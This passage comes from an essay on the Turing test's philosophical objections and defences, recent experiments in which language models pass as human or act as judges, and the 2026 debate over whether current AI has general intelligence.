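The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the test using storage capacity, which Turing had used to date his forecast. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) tries to reconcile the philosophers' view that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence with the strong sense that a real pass would mean something. Shieber's solution is to accept statistical proof instead of logical proof, and the size of Block's table is central to his argument.

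The table needs an entry for everything the judge might type. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, which means that each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible messages. If the judge's side of a chat runs to 500 characters, the number of possible sides is

2^500 ≈ 3 × 10^150.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if every atom could store a complete reply, storing the table would take more than 10^70 universes. A table that covered only one conversation in a million would still need about 10^144 entries.

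Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out the longest test that any table could survive. He assumed that the judge speaks 200 words a minute, or 1,000 characters, which is about 16.7 bits a second. He then imagined a store as large as the universe that holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres across and far smaller than anything physicists can measure. If the table needs at least one bit for each possible input, then

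longest test = log2(bits stored) ÷ 16.7 bits per second = 36.6 seconds.

If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider, the limit would rise by only 0.6 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds when the calculation includes the time a signal travelling at the speed of light takes to arrive from the far parts of the store. For a store with a radius of one mile that held a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

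Those times are for speech, and a judge who types slowly would take longer to reach the table's limit, so the limit is easier to apply as a number of characters. It is about 610 characters for Shieber's universe-sized store and 94 for the one-mile store. Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games asked a witness about four questions. For four questions of 40 characters each, the table would need 2^160 entries, or about 1.5 × 10^48. The universe-sized store could easily hold that many, but at a terabit per cubic centimetre, even a table with one bit per entry would fill more than a billion Earths. A table for the shortest games may therefore be physically possible, but nobody is going to build one.

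The same arithmetic applies to actual machines. At 4 bits per parameter, LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up 1.6 × 10^12 bits. A lookup table of that size, with one bit per entry, could cover only about 40 characters, or eight words, from the judge. The model must therefore be computing its replies, and so must any other machine of feasible size that passes.

This answers Block only in part. Shieber shows that a judge can rule out one way of producing replies without looking inside the machine, but he doesn't dispute that the way a machine produces its replies matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar suggestion to Block in 1978, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this amendment sets a condition on the machine's internal processing, which was his point. He seems right, but Dennett's version is still a usable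 account of what a pass would show.

A bigger gap in Shieber's argument is that it covers only lookup tables, and other kinds of machine could also be unintelligent. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a fairly small tree of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would not need to converse perfectly, because people also misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. He also describes a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the movement of every particle in her body. Simulating a decade instead of an hour only means solving the same equations more times, so this machine avoids the table's exponential growth. Block considers it arguably unintelligent too. That verdict is harder to accept, because the simulation would have to reproduce everything that happens in her brain when she thinks. Still, Shieber's calculation rules out neither machine,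 and knowing that a machine computes its replies doesn't settle whether the computing amounts to thought.

### Judges who are too easy to fool

Block also objected that people are gullible. Weizenbaum's program ELIZA was about 200 lines long, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block argued that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how easily its judges are fooled. Some philosophers think Turing accepted that it does depend on the judges in some way. Proudfoot interprets him as treating intelligence as a response-dependent concept, meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it, but other scholars disagree.

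A defender of the test can reply that Weizenbaum's secretary was not trying to detect a machine. But in Jones and Bergen's experiments, even judges who were trying to detect one sometimes took ELIZA for the human.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the test's design. Judges try to tell machine from human, and they may find no difference either because there is none or because they asked the wrong questions. Someone can always propose another question, so the inquiry has no natural end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that Turing specified ordinary judges so that the test would ignore irrelevant differences. That is fair, but ordinary judges may miss relevant ones too. Experimenters can reduce the problem by including a machine that competent judges ought to catch, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA, although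 catching a weak machine doesn't show that the judges could catch a strong one.

Hayes and Ford also argued that the test is circular because one player must always be judged the machine, so half of humanity would fail it. This argument is weaker, because a person who loses has only seemed less human than a machine on that occasion, and nobody would infer that she can't think.

The philosopher Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that winning a conversation game is not enough to show that a machine thinks, because it is only one of the many abilities that thinking involves. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. He also suspected that a machine might win for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

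The encyclopedia replies that a conversation can draw on arithmetic, the rules of games, politics and much else. It considers it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the imitation game and bad at everything else. This is a good answer if judges test those skills. But the encyclopedia also says that GPT-3 was nowhere near passing, partly because it neither perceives nor acts. Later models have passed short text-only tests, so those tests, at least, require fewer abilities than the encyclopedia assumed.

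### Demanding human quirks

Robert French made the opposite complaint in 1990, arguing that the test was "virtually useless" because a highly intelligent machine could still fail if it lacked small human habits of mind. In his view, the test offers a guarantee "not of intelligence, but of culturally-oriented intelligence".

French's examples concern associations that people make without noticing. People recognise a word faster after a related one, such as "butter" after "bread". A judge who knew people's average recognition times could compare them with a witness's. French also proposed rating games. He thought most English speakers would agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" a good one for a teddy bear, or that a pen would work better as a weapon than a grand piano would as a wheelbarrow. These answers depend on associations formed over a lifetime in a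 particular culture, and he thought it almost impossible to program such associations into a machine.

The encyclopedia is sceptical of French's argument. An experimenter can hide reaction times, just as typing hides voices. The encyclopedia also questions whether the right answers are as clear as French thought. One contributor thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a bear because it resembles a rude word from his student days, and asks whether the piano has wheels. French also seems to have underestimated how many of these associations a machine can learn from text.

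French's objection is about machines that fail the test, and it may well be correct about them. A machine that refused to lie on moral grounds would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. But Turing had already conceded that the test put machines at a disadvantage. If French is right about how hard the test is, a machine that passed under his kind of questioning would give stronger evidence of intelligence than Turing asked for.

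### Dennett's defence

In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett argued that the test is severe enough to show intelligence, because nothing could win an unrestricted game against a probing judge unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. In one of his examples, taken from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a committee denies a group a parade permit either "because they advocated violence" or "because they feared violence". "They" means the group in the first version and the committee in the second, but grammar alone won't tell a reader which. To get both right, a reader needs to know something about committees, parades and politics, so a few short questions can test a great deal of knowledge.

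He compared this with a quick check for whether a city is great, such as whether a visitor can hear a symphony, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish on the same day. A small town could cheat by renting a painting and hiring musicians, athletes and a chef, but only if it knew the list in advance. A judge in a Turing test can ask anything, so a designer can't prepare for each question separately. This partly answers the worry about machines built for the test.

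Individual questions lose their value over time, however. Language models now easily handle sentences like Winograd's, and examples that people have discussed for decades also appear in training text. A judge has to keep inventing questions, or ask for things that combine several skills in an unfamiliar way.

Shieber quotes Dennett's description of the test as a "philosophical conversation stopper" and remarks that the conversation hasn't stopped. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), Dennett wrote that Turing had hoped to end the debate with a test that would satisfy the sceptics. The test cannot satisfy all of them because, as Block's machine shows, no amount of questioning can make a pass logically conclusive.

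Dennett's argument is stronger as a claim about machines that people could build, and experiments can test it by looking for a machine that withstands hard questioning but does badly at other tasks that require thought. The published tests provide little evidence on this because few of their judges asked hard questions. The wager's two-hour interviews could provide better evidence if the committee chooses judges who will use the time to ask them.

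## What judges respond to, and the dispute over today's systems

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in almost three-quarters of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of a machine. If the test measured how human a witness is, a machine could not beat real people so often, because it can't be more human than they are.

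### Fitting the judge's idea of a person

An example with a single clue shows how a machine can come out ahead. Suppose judges expect people to write casually. The machine always does, but only 60% of real people do. When both witnesses write casually, the judge guesses, and the machine wins half the time. When the person writes stiffly, the machine always wins. Its win rate is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

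The machine wins 70% of its games by being more uniformly casual than people are.

Judges' expectations of machines also change. ELIZA's rudeness, for example, would hardly have helped it before people were used to polite chatbots. Jones and Bergen infer that results could therefore change quickly. A machine that passes one year might fail a few years later, after judges have learnt what to look for.

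Ignorance has become a sign that a witness is human for a similar reason. One judge chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Suppose 60% of people can't answer a question, but a language model can answer it 98% of the time. The person is 30 times as likely as the machine not to know the answer (60% ÷ 2%). A correct answer is much weaker evidence, since the machine is only about two and a half times as likely to give one (98% ÷ 40%). But if the model has instructions to claim ignorance half the time, the factor of 30 falls to 1.2, and ignorance is almost useless as evidence.

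Jones and Bergen therefore call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, a machine would probably have failed mainly because it lacked intelligence. Computers have since become very good at arithmetic and chess, and people may now see social skill as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate. This interpretation fits the results well. A pass is still some evidence of intelligence, though, because many judges would not take a witness for a person if it couldn't follow the conversation.

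### Which clues judges miss

*Beyond pass or fail* uses written answers instead of live conversations to test whether judges who fail to spot a machine overlook clues or have none to find. The researchers collected explanations from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 of what the characters were thinking in short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, taken from a psychological test. They kept only correct explanations, so judges could not identify a machine by its mistakes.

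Each of the 3,824 human judges read one story and two answers, one by a person and one by a machine. Half the judges had to identify the human's answer and half the machine's, and all then explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on the pairs that contained its own answers.

The researchers measured twelve features of the answers, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. They used them to study what they call encoding (which features distinguish human from machine text), readout (which features judges use) and meta-readout (which features judges say they use). If machines write longer answers, for example, length is an encoded clue. A judge who uses length to identify the machine has read the clue correctly, but may still wrongly credit the choice to typing errors.

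The text contained enough clues for a statistical formula that weighed the twelve features to identify the source correctly 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers were much closer to human length but had more punctuation and still had fewer typing errors.

The judges did less well. The researchers scored them on a scale where 0 means guessing. A judge with a score of 1 who favours neither the first nor the second answer is right about 69% of the time, and one with a score of 2 about 84%. A negative score means the judge was usually wrong.

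| Machine's answers | Judge | Asked to pick the machine | Asked to pick the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to identify the machine or the human, so it often got the machine right and the human wrong.

People did worse against GPT-5 partly because there were fewer clues and partly because they relied on an outdated one, treating length as a sign of a machine. They also made little use of punctuation and typing errors. The researchers compared the weight judges gave each feature with the weight they should have given it, on a scale from −1 (exactly backwards) to 1 (a perfect match). People scored 0.78 and 0.70 on the two tasks with GPT-4's answers, but 0.62 and 0.35 with GPT-5's. As a judge, GPT-5 scored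 0.92 on both.

Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers and relied more on the current clues. They had no advantage when asked to pick the human's answer, so this is only modest evidence that experience helps.

GPT-5 was worse at explaining its choices than at making them. It often named features it had used, but it was wrong about which way some of them had influenced its choices. Its explanations described detailed, readable and analytical answers as machine-like, although its choices treated those qualities as human. On the same scale from −1 to 1, its explanations scored only 0.30 for how well they matched its choices. People's explanations scored 0.64 and 0.62 in the GPT-4 experiments and were also more accurate than GPT-5's in the later ones. The reasons human judges give are therefore worth studying, though they are far from a complete account.

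The researchers compare GPT-5 to a human expert who has learnt to notice what novices miss. GPT-5 may also have recognised its own style, since it was judging its own answers. Nobody had told either model to pass as human, so the experiments can't show how many clues remain when a machine tries to hide them.

### Language models as judges of the live games

*Inverse Turing Bench*, which Jones co-wrote, comes closer to answering that. It uses 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games, including those in which the machine had a persona prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 picked the human witness more often than the original judges did, with or without the prompt:

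| Judge | Machine without persona prompt | Machine with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 69% | 40% |

The persona prompt worked almost as well on the language models acting as judges as it did on people. It made little difference to GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models. GPTZero was right 89% of the time overall when given only the witnesses' messages. The machines' messages therefore contained detectable signs of their origin even in games that people found very hard to judge.

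When the machine was ELIZA, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while both language-model judges caught it every time. GPTZero seems to detect language models rather than machines in general. All three judges were also newer than the witnesses and may have learnt from text those witnesses produced, so they might do worse against current models.

None of this is evidence for or against a machine's intelligence. A lack of typing errors, like handwriting, can identify the writer without showing whether the writer understood the subject. Even if a detector could distinguish all machine text from human text, the machines' answers about the stories would still be correct.

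### The claim that machines already have general intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues), published in *Nature* in February 2026, argued that current language models have general intelligence. Its four authors come from philosophy, data science and linguistics. One of them, Leon Bergen, is a different person from the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests.

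They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California San Diego, explains that they don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. A system also doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass human abilities.

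Their argument about evidence resembles Turing's. They want people to judge whether machines understand in the same way people judge each other, by "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes that phrase from the article.

They then describe three levels of evidence. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The authors think the best language models have reached the first two levels and conclude that, if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

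The conclusion therefore depends much less on the Turing test than on how well the models solve problems. Even someone who dismissed every pass because the judges were easy to fool could accept that the models converse adequately, since they can do that without passing as human.

Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that language models don't need a body to be intelligent, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They concede that the models don't set their own goals, but think an oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent. They also accept that a model needs far more examples than a child to learn a concept, but think this matters little because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. This argument holds if intelligence means what a system can do now, but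 slow learning is a serious shortcoming if intelligence means being able to pick up new skills.

### Replies to the claim

Philosophers responded in the comments on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site. Daniel Story pointed out that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. The alien on the radio might therefore be intelligent without being generally intelligent by the article's definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that "almost all" allows for these exceptions, but they would have to say how many. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the article's comparison with an oracle ruled this out too quickly.

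Tim Maudlin objected to judging machines and people by the same behaviour. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance in a grocery shop, but not if many people have spent years making things that look like fruit. Similarly, he argued, a machine's origin and workings are relevant to whether its answers show intelligence. He is right that this weakens the evidence from behaviour. He also said that no output, however good, would be enough to convince him, because a lookup table like Block's could produce it. But he treats attributing intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, and a table too large to exist is a poor explanation of what a real machine does.

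The AI critic Gary Marcus and two colleagues replied in Nature. In a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that claims like this one confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the argument rests on functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the argument for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and considers the question a bigger problem than the answer.

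### Dropping imitation as the measure

In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues published "The next Turing tests" in *Science*. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, they reject measuring AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. They think this standard still shapes talk of AGI and superintelligence, although researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago.

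They propose asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role ("diversity"), whether working with it makes people more capable ("partnership"), and whether using it benefits society ("systemicity"). For a medical chatbot, this might mean checking whether it recognises when a case is beyond its abilities, whether doctors who rely on it lose their own skills, and whether patients in general become healthier, with little weight given to whether it could pass for a doctor in conversation.

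Hernández-Orallo has long wanted to move on from the Turing test. In an article marking its seventieth anniversary, he recalled that two decades earlier he had called for tests that were "non-anthropomorphic" and gave more than a yes or no (Hernández-Orallo, 2020). Speakers at a later Cambridge conference broadly agreed. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* reports their consensus that the test is not dead but has become a limiting metaphor.

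*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for improving the test instead of abandoning it. It compares a simple version with an enhanced one in which people chat with both witnesses side by side. It concludes that AI easily deceives people in simple settings, but that more structured tests reveal deeper differences. Jones and Bergen's results complicate this conclusion, because machines passed their test even though the judges had both witnesses side by side.

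The three proposals in Science would be better guides to whether a hospital should use a chatbot, but a good result on all of them would not settle whether the chatbot thinks. They would also take much longer to carry out, since loss of skill and effects on society may not show for years.

### Ng's test of work

The AI researcher Andrew Ng also wants to stop rewarding machines for pretending to be human, but he would keep the judge. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), he proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that takes several days. The machine, or a skilled professional for comparison, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs a job that can be done remotely, and might, for example, train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does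 the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng argues that the original test rewards the wrong things, since programs in the Loebner Prize competition needed to imitate human typing errors to fool judges. He also distrusts benchmarks with fixed questions, because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. To avoid this, he would let judges set tasks that the machine's developers haven't seen, as in Turing's design.

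A machine in Ng's test can use everything it knows, so it is not under the pressure to seem ignorant that Jones and Bergen describe. It also has to learn a job, which most conversations in the published Turing tests did not require. But doing one job can't show that a machine is generally intelligent. A specialised call-centre program might pass if the judge happened to choose call-centre work. Ng also does not specify how many jobs the machine must do or how to compare the quality of the work.

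### Disagreements about facts and about words

Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, which is close to the definition in Nature. He still regarded AGI as a distant possibility in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*, while Chen and colleagues thought it had arrived. They disagree partly about the definition, because Ng's "any" is stricter than Nature's "almost all", and partly about what the machines can do. Experiments can test the second point, for example by checking whether a model that can win an olympiad medal can also learn an ordinary job in a week.

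Marcus's objection is factual too. If high scores don't carry over to unfamiliar problems, researchers should be able to show this with problems that no developer has seen. The same goes for the claim that language models only recombine their training data and must therefore fail at anything really new.

More facts would not settle the dispute over bodies, goals or slow learning, because Story and Conner could agree with Chen and colleagues about everything a language model does and still disagree about whether to call it "general intelligence". Maudlin and Salvaggio raise a deeper question about meaning by asking whether intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

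Even whether people have general intelligence is partly a question of wording. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) says they don't, because their limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. It reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk criticize this argument for confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They call the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both sides can accept that people's time and memory are limited.

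The Science article is compatible with what Chen and colleagues say language models can do. It objects to placing every system on a single scale that leads to human level and beyond. Whether such a scale is useful depends partly on whether a machine that is good at one task tends to be good at others. Among people in rich countries, IQ scores often predict success at school and work. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns against assuming the same of AI, whose abilities don't go together the way people's do. If a machine can be brilliant at one task and hopeless at another that people find equally easy, a single level of intelligence is a poor guide to what it can do.

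Ng's test could narrow the dispute more than another Turing test would. If machines did as well as skilled people in a wide range of unannounced jobs, Ng would have little reason to keep calling AGI distant. If they failed in most jobs, Chen and colleagues would have to drop their claim that machines can do almost all human cognitive tasks, or explain why those failures don't count.
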